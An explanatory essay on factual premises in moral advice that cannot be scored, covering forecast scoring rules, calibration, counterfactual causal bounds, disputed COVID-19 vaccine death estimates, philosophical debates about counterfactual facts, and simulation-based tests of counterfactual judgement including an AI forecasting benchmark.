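# Unscorable premises in moral advice: counterfactuals, long horizons and rare catastrophes

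## Factual premises in moral advice and what it takes to score them

Moral advice is advice on what someone ought to do. People get it from relatives, doctors, clergy, charities and government advisers, and many now ask AI systems. Each recommendation rests on at least one value premise, a claim about what matters, and at least one factual premise, a claim about how the world is, was, will be or would have been. "You should give blood this week" depends on the value premise that helping strangers is worth an hour's discomfort and the factual premise that the hospital is short of blood.

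A phone call to the hospital would settle that factual premise, but others are much harder to check. They may concern what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, effects decades ahead, or catastrophes so rare that they have left almost no record. A factual premise is unscorable if no outcomes, or too few, will be available in time to grade it. Advice on charity, public health, education and disaster prevention often depends on such premises.

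### Values and facts in one recommendation

The split between values and facts goes back at least to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who complained that moral writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. Other interpreters think Hume made the narrower claim that people could not have first formed ideas of virtue and vice without feelings of approval and disapproval. On that reading, someone who already has those ideas may infer particular moral conclusions from facts. The dispute makes little difference to practical advice, because on either reading an adviser needs facts to get from a moral concern to a particular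 act.

Charles Stevenson, a mid-twentieth-century American philosopher, drew a related distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his example of a union and a company arguing over wages. They disagree in attitude because they want different things. They may also disagree in belief, about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Stevenson held that the two sides might remain opposed even after settling every factual question. They might also come to want the same thing while some factual questions stayed open, because the answers would no longer affect what they wanted. An evaluator therefore needs to grade only those facts in an adviser's answer that could change the recommendation.

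How much practical disagreement comes from facts is an empirical question. Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, argued that any policy conclusion rests on a prediction about the consequences of doing one thing rather than another. In his example, supporters and opponents of a legal minimum wage both wanted a living wage for everyone, but supporters predicted that the law would reduce poverty and opponents that it would increase it by putting people out of work. Friedman guessed that most policy disputes among disinterested citizens in the West had this form.

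*Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) reports a 1996 survey of 65 labor economists and 69 public economists at leading American research universities. Of 13 policy proposals, only a rise in the gasoline tax drew a strong consensus. The economists' positions usually tracked their values more closely than their estimates of the relevant quantities, such as how employment responds to wages. That counts against Friedman's guess about where disagreement comes from, at least within this group. The more basic point holds anyway, because an economist who cares greatly about the poor still needs to predict the effects of a minimum wage before backing one. The survey also gives a reason to grade predictions, since the economists' confidence was a poor guide to how much they knew. On most questions, a large proportion of their 95% confidence intervals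 did not contain even the group's average best estimate.

### A minister with three options

Suppose a health minister has enough money for only one of three programmes. She can buy bed nets that will save 1,000 lives if no other donor would have paid for them. She can fund preschools, whose benefit is that the children earn more as adults, decades later. Or she can fund laboratory safety, which would make a pandemic that kills 10 million people a tenth less likely each year for ten years.

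Two advisers with the same values can still recommend different programmes. Suppose both want to save as many lives as possible and count every life equally. One puts the yearly chance of the pandemic at 1 in 1,000. A tenth of that, summed over ten years, is 1 in 1,000, and multiplying by 10 million deaths gives 10,000 lives saved on average. Laboratory safety then looks ten times as good as the nets. The other adviser puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100,000. The same arithmetic gives 100 lives, so that adviser recommends the nets. The two options are equally good at a break-even probability between these estimates.

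The figure for the nets is no more certain. If a foreign charity was about to buy the same nets, the minister's purchase adds little beyond any good the charity does with the money it saves. Evaluating preschools requires a further value premise about how much extra income is worth as much as a life. It also requires a forecast of how much more these children will earn at forty than they would have without preschool.

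### Scoring a forecast

To score a factual premise, an evaluator needs a claim precise enough that people will agree on whether it came true, a stated probability, an observed outcome, and enough similar cases to tell skill from luck. Some of the minister's premises meet all four conditions. For example, an adviser might give an 80% chance that a particular shipment of nets will clear customs by 1 March. The outcome will be known by 2 March, and later shipments will provide similar cases.

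A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the adviser gives a shipment an 80% chance of clearing on time and it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it is late, the score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. If the adviser says 80% for each of five shipments and four clear on time, the average score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5, or 0.16. Someone with no opinion who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25 whatever happened, so the adviser did better.

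The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected. The original formula added the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the range now usual for yes-or-no questions. In Brier's example of ten real forecasts, it rained on three occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored worse, at 0.42, even though that was the true frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. The difference measures how well the forecaster could tell one occasion from another.

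A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state the condition for penalties, where lower is better: if a forecaster believes the probabilities are Q, then no other report P has a lower expected penalty than Q itself. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score passes this test. Take an adviser who believes an event is 70% likely and reports some probability p. The expected score is

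0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when p is 0.7. Reporting 50% raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

Some other plausible formulas don't encourage honesty. One is the gap between probability and outcome without squaring it, which *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives as an example of an improper rule. Under it, the same adviser expects a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so exaggerating lowers the expected penalty. The Brier score encourages honesty only through the score an adviser expects to receive, so it does nothing to discourage overstating a probability when there will never be an outcome to score it against.

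Repetition matters because the better forecaster can easily lose on a single case. Suppose one adviser says 70% about events that happen 70% of the time, and a rival always says 50%. The first adviser has a 30% chance of getting the worse score on any one event. Over ten independent events, the first adviser finishes behind 15% of the time and ties 20% of the time. Over a hundred, the chance of finishing behind falls to about 1%, so evaluators compare average scores over many cases. Even then, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. The logarithmic score, for example, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. An evaluator who cares most about confident mistakes therefore has a reason to prefer the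 logarithmic score.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. For example, events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Brier's paper includes an early calibration check on 85 rain forecasts. It rained about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%. The forecasts were informative, but the high probabilities were much too high.

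A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and what Foster and Hart call refinement, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among the days that received the same forecast. The forecaster who always says 50% puts wet and dry days together, so the refinement part is as bad as it could be in such a climate. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run by following a mechanical procedure, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998.

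A forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry day distinguishes the two perfectly but gives the wrong probabilities. Anyone with the record can correct them by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. Foster and Hart show that a simple version of this correction works as the forecasts come in, replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that received the same forecast. The correction depends on having those earlier outcomes. If an adviser habitually states twice the true probability of a pandemic, and there is no record of pandemics to compare with the advice, the minister cannot know to halve the number.

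### Where the minister's premises fall short

The case for the nets depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been done differently. Once the minister has paid, nobody can observe whether another donor would have paid in her place, because the situation in which she didn't pay never happened. The donor's budget or private emails might still make one answer more likely.

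Adult earnings do become observable, but too late for a forecast's score to help with this year's budget. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and learning the outcome. For a four-year-old's earnings at forty, the horizon is 36 years, by which time the minister will have left office and the adviser will probably have retired.

A pandemic that kills 10 million people would be unmistakable, and each year without one also counts as an outcome, but such pandemics are too rare to test forecasts well. If one adviser puts the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, ten years without such a pandemic is the most likely result under either estimate, so it would do very little to show which adviser was right.

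A single premise can have all of these defects. The claim that a laboratory safety programme will cut the chance of a pandemic by a tenth compares the world with the programme to the world without it, and only one of those will exist. The programme also runs for ten years, well beyond the minister's decision, and pandemics are very rare. The preschool premise has two of the defects. Waiting 36 years removes the delay, but the adult's payslip still shows only what that person earns, not what they would have earned without preschool.

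### Problems that resemble unscorability

Several other faults in moral advice also prevent scoring, and they need different remedies. One is vagueness. "Preschool gives children a better start" has no clear test, but an adviser can restate it as "these preschools will raise average earnings at age forty by at least 5%". This precision makes it clear that the claim is still unscorable for the minister's purposes because of its long horizon.

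Moral advice can also depend on disputed values, such as how much extra income matters as much as one saved life. An answer to that question is not a forecast, so it can't be scored against any outcome, however soon the outcome arrives. Calling the question an untested factual premise would wrongly suggest that more data could settle it.

Other questions could be scored, but nobody has tried yet. For example, nobody may know today how many households in the district already own a bed net, but a survey could establish the number within a month. Many claims about the past could be scored too. Friedman noted that a prediction can concern the past, as when a theory implies that something happened in 1906 and a search of the records then confirms or contradicts it. A premise about the past is unscorable only if the evidence is gone or if, like the claim about the other donor, it concerns something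 that never happened.

### Trust in an adviser

When premises can be scored, people can trust an adviser based on their record without understanding how they reach a judgement, as most people do with weather forecasts. A record on customs dates is much weaker evidence of how reliable an adviser is on pandemics. It may show that the adviser is careful and honest about uncertainty, but the skill it measures may not carry over. An adviser can therefore have an excellent average score and still be badly wrong about the one premise that decides the recommendation.

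It is also unclear whether people use an adviser's record when they have one. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments with British participants, using everyday dilemmas and advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell a laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. The advice relied on factual premises as well as values. The argument for selling online included a prediction that the uncle would probably understand. One premise of the argument for keeping the promise was that the uncle's gratitude would bring more joy than the extra money could.

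In the first experiment, 189 participants judged six dilemmas on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Some read that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants who saw selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who saw altruistic advice. The stated source did not significantly change this effect, even though participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable.

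The second experiment tested the effect of past performance more directly. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot named AdviceAI their own questions, then read its advice on the original dilemma and answered again. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice in the early exchanges. For example, it told one participant who asked about teammates who did no work to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the bad chatbot's advice at −33 on average and the good chatbot's at 38. Yet the advice on the final dilemma, which was the same text in both groups, changed their answers by amounts that did not differ significantly, with an average change of 18.5 points out of 100. After that one sensible answer, the bad chatbot's average rating rose to about zero.

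A real effect can fall short of statistical significance, so the size of the estimate matters. Selfish and altruistic advice pushed answers about 24 points apart among people who had used the good chatbot, and about 5 points further apart among those who had used the bad one. The margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 10 points either way. The data are therefore consistent with a bad record weakening the advice's effect by perhaps 5 points, but not with it cancelling the effect.

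In the third experiment, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons. All 663 participants used the good chatbot and received a selfish recommendation. It came with good reasons, with only a neutral summary of the dilemma, or with absurd reasons, such as a warning that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Good reasons persuaded people no more than the neutral summary did. Across those two groups, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale from −50 to 50, towards the selfish end. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people judge AI moral advice by each response rather than by the chatbot's past performance, and go along with an answer if it seems good enough.

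The experiments used low-stakes dilemmas, and the "record" was a few exchanges of visibly good or bad advice rather than a table of scored forecasts. A minister with a staff of analysts may well be more careful. But checking each answer for obvious nonsense, as participants tended to do, would be a weak safeguard for her. It would catch a claim that a laptop is sentient, but it wouldn't help her tell whether the yearly risk of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, since both figures look reasonable in a briefing paper.

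## What would have happened otherwise

The health minister's case for buying bed nets depends on the claim that a foreign charity would not have bought them if she hadn't. Most advice about helping people contains a claim like this, because an action does good only if things would have gone worse without it. Statisticians have worked out how much can be learned from data about such counterfactuals, but philosophers disagree about whether there is always a fact about what would have happened.

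### The missing outcome

The statistician Donald Rubin set out the standard framework in the 1970s. Each case has two potential outcomes, one with the action and one without it, and the effect of the action is the difference between them. A patient who takes a drug never sees what would have happened without it. Paul Holland, another statistician, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

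A randomised trial can estimate what would have happened otherwise for a group. Researchers decide by lot who takes the drug, so with enough patients the treated and untreated groups are alike on average in age, health and how they would respond. The untreated group's recovery rate is then a good estimate of what the treated group's rate would have been without the drug. If 70% recover with the drug and 50% without it, the drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points.

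That average leaves open what the drug does to individuals. Here are two invented populations of 100 patients that would produce the same trial results:

| Patients who would recover | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the drug | 50 | 20 |
| Only with the drug | 20 | 50 |
| Only without the drug | 0 | 30 |
| In neither case | 30 | 0 |

A drug helps 20 people and harms nobody in population A, while in population B it helps 50 and harms 30. A larger trial would not help researchers distinguish the two populations, because nobody can both give the same patient the drug and withhold it.

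These two populations are the extremes. The number helped minus the number harmed must equal 20, so the drug helps at least 20 people. It can't help more than 50, because only 50 would fail to recover without it. The share helped therefore lies between 20% and 50%, and the share harmed between 0% and 30%. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, give the general rule. If P₁ is the recovery rate with the drug and P₀ the rate without it, then

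max(0, P₁ − P₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀).

Someone who took the drug and recovered may instead want to know whether the drug was responsible. Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the probability that such a patient would not have recovered without the drug. Of the 70 treated patients who recover, between 20 and 50 needed the drug, so the probability is between 29% and 71%.

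Courts face the same question when someone blames an illness on a chemical. Many have required that exposure at least double the risk, reasoning that the chemical is then more likely than not to have caused the illness. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious. If exposure multiplies the risk by R, and nothing else explains the difference, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/R, which exceeds one half when R exceeds 2. The actual probability can be higher. A chemical that raised the risk from 50% to 70% would fail the courts' test, although the probability that it caused a given victim's illness could be as high as 71%.

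The ranges are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved a single formula for sharp bounds that combines experimental and observational data and covers several possible treatments and outcomes. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that partial knowledge of what causes what can also narrow the ranges. The most powerful assumption is that the drug never prevents a recovery. This rules out every population except A and shrinks the ranges to single numbers, 20% for the share helped and 29% for the probability of necessity.

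### Whether the hidden shares matter

The British statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2000 to basing conclusions on quantities of this kind. He argued that if populations A and B would produce the same data in any trial, no scientific conclusion should depend on which of them is real. A patient deciding whether to take the drug does not need to know which is real either, because the 70% chance of recovery with it and the 50% chance without it are enough to make the choice.

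One reply is that we can learn more about the hidden shares from evidence than the objection implies. Suppose the trial result still holds, and another 100 people from the same population choose whether to take the drug. Fifty take it, and 45 of them recover. The other fifty decline it, and 35 of them recover. According to the trial, about 70 of the 100 would recover if everybody took the drug. Since 45 of those are people who chose it, only 25 of the decliners would recover with it. Yet 35 of the decliners recovered without it, so the drug would have prevented recovery in at least 10 of them.

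The same reasoning applied to the people who took the drug shows that it helped at least 30 of them. With both sets of data, Tian and Pearl's formulas put the share helped between 30% and 50%, the share harmed between 10% and 30%, and the probability of necessity between 67% and 78%. The two sets of data together rule out Population A and the assumption that the drug never does harm. Dawid's point still applies within these ranges, which more data of the same two kinds would not narrow further.

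A second reply is that Dawid's patient cares only about the chance of recovering, but many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and they need to know how many people the drug harms. If each person harmed counts twice as much as each person helped, the drug scores 20 in population A and 50 − 60, or −10, in population B. The recommendation then depends on whether the population is A or B, which the trial cannot reveal. Whether a counterfactual is a premise of the advice therefore depends partly on the values the advice is based on.

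### How many deaths did COVID-19 vaccines prevent?

Researchers have had to estimate how many people would have died without vaccines, because no trial has compared a world with vaccines to one without them. Their estimates differ enormously.

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the epidemic to each of 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then reran it without vaccines. They did this once using officially reported COVID-19 deaths and once using excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal years. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, used a much simpler calculation for the whole world and estimated that vaccination prevented 2.5 million deaths. *JAMA Health Forum* later published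 their study with the same main result.

| Estimate | Period | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, reported deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 14.4 million |
| Watson and colleagues, excess deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 19.8 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, before the Omicron variant | Start of vaccination to November 2021 | 1.1 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, whole study | Start of vaccination to October 2024 | 2.5 million |

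Comparing 19.8 million with 2.5 million understates the disagreement, because the lower figure covers almost four years. When the estimates cover roughly the same period, Watson and colleagues' two figures are 13 and 18 times as high as Ioannidis and colleagues' figure.

Part of the gap comes from how far the virus would have spread. Watson and colleagues used death figures to infer how readily the virus spread in each country over time, setting aside immunity, and kept that trend the same in the simulated world without vaccines. But many rich countries lifted restrictions in 2021 because so many people had been vaccinated, so the simulation includes reopenings that depended on vaccines. In the version based on excess deaths, about 6 million people had died before vaccination began, and 31.4 million more would have died in the next year without it. Governments and frightened citizens would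 probably have responded to such a toll. Watson and colleagues did not adjust for this because such reactions are hard to predict, and they say that the result depends heavily on the counterfactual chosen.

Ioannidis and colleagues estimated the deaths prevented in each age group by multiplying the number of people vaccinated, the share of them who would otherwise have caught the virus, the death rate among infected unvaccinated people, and the proportion by which vaccination reduced that risk. For the period before Omicron, they assumed that 20% of vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus, but they call this figure very uncertain and also tried 10% and 40%. At 40%, the estimate for that period doubles to 2.2 million deaths prevented. Even at 100% it would be only about 5.5 million, so the assumed infection rate cannot explain the whole gap.

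The simpler calculation leaves out the protection that vaccines gave to other people, but that can't explain the whole gap between the two estimates either. Watson and colleagues attribute 79% of their estimated 19.8 million averted deaths, or 15.5 million, to direct protection of the vaccinated.

Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about how deadly the virus was. If everyone had caught it once without a vaccine, the fatality rates that Ioannidis and colleagues used would imply about 14.8 million deaths. The lower of the two simulations by Watson and colleagues has 18.1 million deaths in one year without vaccines, even though it excludes China. No assumption about lockdowns could reconcile those figures unless many people caught the virus more than once. Ioannidis and colleagues blame the earlier model's high fatality rates, especially for old people, along with optimistic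 figures for vaccine effectiveness and the unreliability of complex models.

This part of the dispute is about what actually happened. Blood surveys can show how many people caught the virus, and better death records can show how many it killed. Death records are poor in many countries, and Watson and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that 40% of deaths in 2020 went unregistered. For low-income countries, their estimate of deaths prevented is about nine times higher when based on excess deaths rather than reported deaths. Better measurement could shrink the gap a good deal, but it would not show what governments would have done in 2021 without a vaccine.

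The published margins of error show little of this. Watson and colleagues' 95% interval for their higher estimate, 19.1 to 20.4 million, covers uncertainty about the numbers in the model but not the possibility that people would have behaved differently. Ioannidis and colleagues give a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million for the whole period, found by changing one assumption at a time, and warn that the true uncertainty is wider. A few months of results would reveal that a weather forecaster's 95% intervals were too narrow, but no such results will arrive for these estimates.

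Some recommendations hold despite the disagreement. Using the higher estimate, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, found that the $79.4 billion spent developing and delivering the vaccines brought a net return of between $59.70 and $809 per dollar, depending on how they valued health. Dividing all the benefits by 18 would lower the net return to roughly $2.40 to $44 per dollar, which still favours developing the vaccines. The calculation also holds restrictions fixed, so it excludes the benefit of avoiding lockdowns that vaccines made unnecessary.

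Advice about vaccinating young people is more sensitive. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that vaccination prevented about one death per 100,000 doses among people under 30, assuming that group received a sixth of all doses. At that rate, rare side effects and benefits other than preventing deaths could determine the advice.

### An untossed coin

Both teams were trying to estimate how many people would have died. Some philosophers doubt that this number exists, though it seems natural to suppose that it does and that nobody can observe it. To see why they doubt it, suppose a fair coin stays in someone's pocket. There may be no fact about how it would have landed if they had tossed it.

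The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker gave the two best-known accounts of claims about what would have happened. Both use the idea of a possible world, a complete way that things could have gone. For Lewis, "if she had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads in all the worlds where she tosses it that are otherwise most like ours. It lands heads in some of those worlds and tails in others, so the claim is false, and so is the matching claim about tails.

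Stalnaker held that there is always exactly one closest world, but with a fair coin, nothing settles which world that is. "It would have landed heads" is true if the coin lands heads in the closest world and false if it lands tails there, so with the closest world unsettled, the claim is neither true nor false. "It would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is still true, because it holds whichever world is closest.

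The difference affects scoring. Suppose a forecaster gives each claim a probability of 50%. On Lewis's account, an all-knowing evaluator would code both outcomes as 0. The forecaster would then earn a Brier score of 0.25 on each claim, while someone who gave both a probability of zero would score perfectly. On Stalnaker's account, the evaluator would have nothing to code. Yet 50% looks like the sensible answer, presumably because people take the question to be about the chance of heads.

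Many practical counterfactuals are more secure than this one. If the foreign charity had signed a contract to buy the nets unless the government did so by Friday, the contract is excellent evidence that it would have bought them. If its board was evenly split and one member was still undecided, the case is more like the coin. Large totals can also be secure when individual outcomes are not. A thousand tosses would almost certainly have produced at least 400 heads, even if there is no fact about the exact number. Similarly, it can be beyond reasonable doubt that many more people would have died without vaccines, even if there is no fact about whether the number of additional deaths would have been 19,810,000.

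### Hájek's case against counterfactual consequences

The Australian philosopher Alan Hájek thinks the problem reaches the foundations of a major moral theory. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences, whatever the person acting could have known. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that the theory needs facts that do not exist. His example is someone who helps an old lady across the street when they could have gone to the pub. The argument runs as follows:

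1. The theory has to compare the consequences of helping her with the consequences of going to the pub.
2. Nobody went to the pub, so that action has no consequences. The theory must mean the consequences it would have had.
3. Those consequences run to the end of history, and they depend on chance events, such as lotteries and which sperm reaches which egg.
4. There is no truth about how a chance event would have turned out if it never took place.
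5. So there is no truth about the total value of what would have followed from going to the pub, and no truth about whether helping the old lady was better.

Someone might object to the fourth step by supposing the world is deterministic, so that its exact state at one moment fixes everything afterwards. Hájek replies that "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't describe an exact state. It leaves open the millisecond at which the person arrives, and a tiny difference in timing can change who meets whom, which children they have, and whether their descendants are saints or tyrants.

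Making the description more precise creates another problem. People can choose to go to the pub, but not to walk in at 17 milliseconds past the second. Hájek calls this clumsiness. Even if God told someone which millisecond was best, they couldn't act on the information. An exact description of one person's arrival would also leave out the state of the rest of the world, which affects what happens next too.

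The main alternative is to accept that there is a brute fact about how each untossed coin would have landed. Defenders of this view argue that "this coin will land heads" can be true today even though the toss is a matter of chance, so perhaps "it would have landed heads" can be true in the same way. Hájek answers that most predictions have a "moment of reckoning" that makes them true or false, such as the coin landing. A counterfactual about a coin that was never tossed has no such moment, and nothing in the ordinary world seems able to make it true. These brute facts would therefore be strange, which is a reason to doubt them but not a disproof.

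The argument is strongest against theories that count every consequence until the end of time. It is common sense that the old lady would have waited longer at the kerb if nobody had helped her. Hájek thinks most such ordinary counterfactuals are false, because something unlikely might have happened instead, but he admits that this view is unusual and doesn't rely on it. Other moral theories face the same problem to the extent that they give weight to distant consequences. Someone who thinks promises matter may still break one to prevent a disaster, and then needs a view about what would have happened otherwise.

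### Regret without a hidden fact

Khoo (2022), in *No fact of the middle*, gives another argument against the brute facts, which Khoo calls middle facts. These are truths about what would have happened that do not follow from any facts about what did happen or how the world works. If there were such facts, nobody could know them. Khoo argues that people would then be unsure whether regret was fitting in cases where they clearly know that it is.

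Suppose a father refuses, for no good reason, a treatment that had a 50% chance of saving his child, and the child dies. His regret is clearly fitting. If there were a hidden fact about whether the treatment would have worked, he might have to wonder whether there was anything to regret. A believer in such middle facts can answer that he regrets throwing away a good chance, which he knows he did. The strength of Khoo's argument depends on whether regret is fitting because of the chance he gave up or because of what would have happened.

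The untossed coin also poses a difficulty for Khoo. Without middle facts, it is not true that the coin would have landed heads, yet people naturally say that, for all they know, it would have. Khoo argues that these two thoughts are compatible.

Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, asks how "ought" applies in such cases. A doctor may hand a patient pills that the patient does not know are poisonous. Given what the patient knows, they ought to take the pills, but in an objective sense they ought to throw them away. Hare argues that this objective sense covers two ideas that can have different implications: what a well-meaning person who knew everything would want the patient to do, and what there is most reason to do.

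Hare gives the example of a wheel with red and black sectors. Where the wheel stops depends on the exact force of the spin, so if nobody spins it, there is no fact about which colour would have come up. Suppose red would have paid $1,000 and black would have cost $1. A person who declined to spin had excellent reason to do so, but no fact shows that they missed out on $1,000. This suggests that people looking back on advice can fault an adviser for ignoring good odds, even if there is no truth about whether following better advice would have turned out well.

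### Advice that relies on chances

Hájek's own solution replaces "what would happen" with chances. An action's objective value is then the average value of its possible consequences, weighted by their chances given the action. A subjective version uses the probabilities that the person acting assigns, or that a rational person would assign on the evidence.

Judging actions by the chances of their outcomes handles cases that the older theory, which looks only at what would happen, cannot. A psychopath could wire a doomsday device to a fair coin so that heads would kill billions of people. It is not true that billions would die if he did it, because the coin might land tails, so the older theory misses the main thing wrong with the plan. Judged by its chances, the plan is clearly wrong. Clumsiness also becomes harmless on this view, since arriving at the pub a millisecond later hardly changes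 the likelihood of anything. An adviser can often tell which of two actions has the better prospects without knowing any exact probability, though it is harder to say whether this works for the very distant effects of ordinary choices.

This solution works well for the minister, because she needs only the probability q that the charity will buy the nets if she doesn't, not a hidden truth about the charity. If we ignore what the charity might do with the money it saved, her purchase saves 1,000 × (1 − q) lives on average. The more sceptical adviser calculated that the laboratory programme would save 100 lives. On that figure, she should buy the nets if q is below 90% and fund the laboratories if it is above 90%.

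But somebody still has to supply a value for q. Hájek adopts Lewis's principle that a rational person who knows the chance of an event should expect it with that probability. The principle is easy to apply to a coin, but nobody knows the chance that a charity's board will vote a certain way, so two reasonable advisers may say 20% and 95%. Chances also give only a partial answer to people who care about who gets harmed, since the chances of recovery are the same in populations A and B but the drug hurts more people in one than in the other.

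The forecast q can be scored only if the minister turns the nets down, because the charity then either buys them or doesn't. Her choice depends on the advice, so the adviser can influence whether the forecast is scored.

Suppose an adviser who favours bed nets privately thinks the charity is 95% likely to step in. If he reports this honestly, the minister funds the laboratories, and the forecast can be checked against what the charity does. If he says 20% instead, buying the nets appears to save 800 lives, so the minister buys them and nobody learns whether the charity would have stepped in. Even a proper scoring rule can't discourage this, because the false forecast is never tested. If the minister faced many such purchases, she could decide a few by lottery, regardless of the advice, and give extra weight to the forecasts tested that way. With a single purchase, she has to judge the 20%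 by the adviser's reasons for it.

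## Testing counterfactual judgement where both outcomes can be seen

Once the minister has bought the nets herself, nobody can see what the foreign charity would have done if she hadn't. She can still test whether an adviser is good at such questions by asking similar ones with checkable answers. This is a proxy test, which measures something observable and uses the result as evidence about an unscorable premise. Researchers have tested counterfactual judgement in simulated worlds, where they can run events twice, and against real experiments whose results they kept from the forecaster. A decision-maker can also create test cases by leaving some decisions to chance.

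### Running a simulated world twice

Researchers can save a computer game, copy the file, change one thing in the copy and let both versions continue. A forecaster who has seen only the saved position predicts what will happen in the changed version, and the researchers score the prediction.

In the late 2010s, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up a programme called FOCUS to study counterfactual judgement. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* gives the motive for the programme. Analysts who review a failure often conclude that they would have avoided it by, say, double-checking their assumptions, but little research had measured how often such conclusions are right. FOCUS had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. IARPA says the programme improved analysts'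 answers to counterfactual questions, but gives no accuracy figures.

In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues report some results from one FOCUS competition. Participants trained for an hour on one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. They then worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days, answering 18 questions about three altered scenarios. Each person looked at comparable past cases, built a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast, then revised the forecast after discussing disagreements with the team.

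The researchers compared ways of combining the team members' forecasts. Including each person's first forecast as well as the last one worked best, but it improved on a plain average by only 0.0066. Giving more weight to people who had been more accurate about the factual outcomes made the result worse by 0.0019. These differences are tiny and come without margins of error, but there is no evidence in them that the people with the best record on what did happen are also the best at judging what would have happened.

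### ForecastBench-Sim

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave AI models a similar test using Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, collect gold and fight wars. The models read a report of about 300 lines on the state of a game at turn 60, along with its history, then answered questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation called Komi would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The full set has 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 games, with horizons from 30 to 210 turns.

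Most of the benchmark consists of ordinary forecasts, with no change to the game. For nine selected models, the average Brier score (lower is better) rose from 0.205 at the nearest horizon to a peak of 0.287 at 150 turns, and was 0.264 at the farthest. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the models would have done better at long range by doing that. They scored below 0.032 on questions about facts already in the reports, so misreading alone does not explain their poor forecasts.

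For the counterfactual test, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game and either switched one civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model forecast the outcome once without being told about the change and once after being told, and the researchers compared both forecasts with what happened in the changed game. On average, all nine models' forecasts were closer to the outcome when they were told about the change, with gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This is an easy test to pass, because a model only has to improve on a forecast it made without that information.

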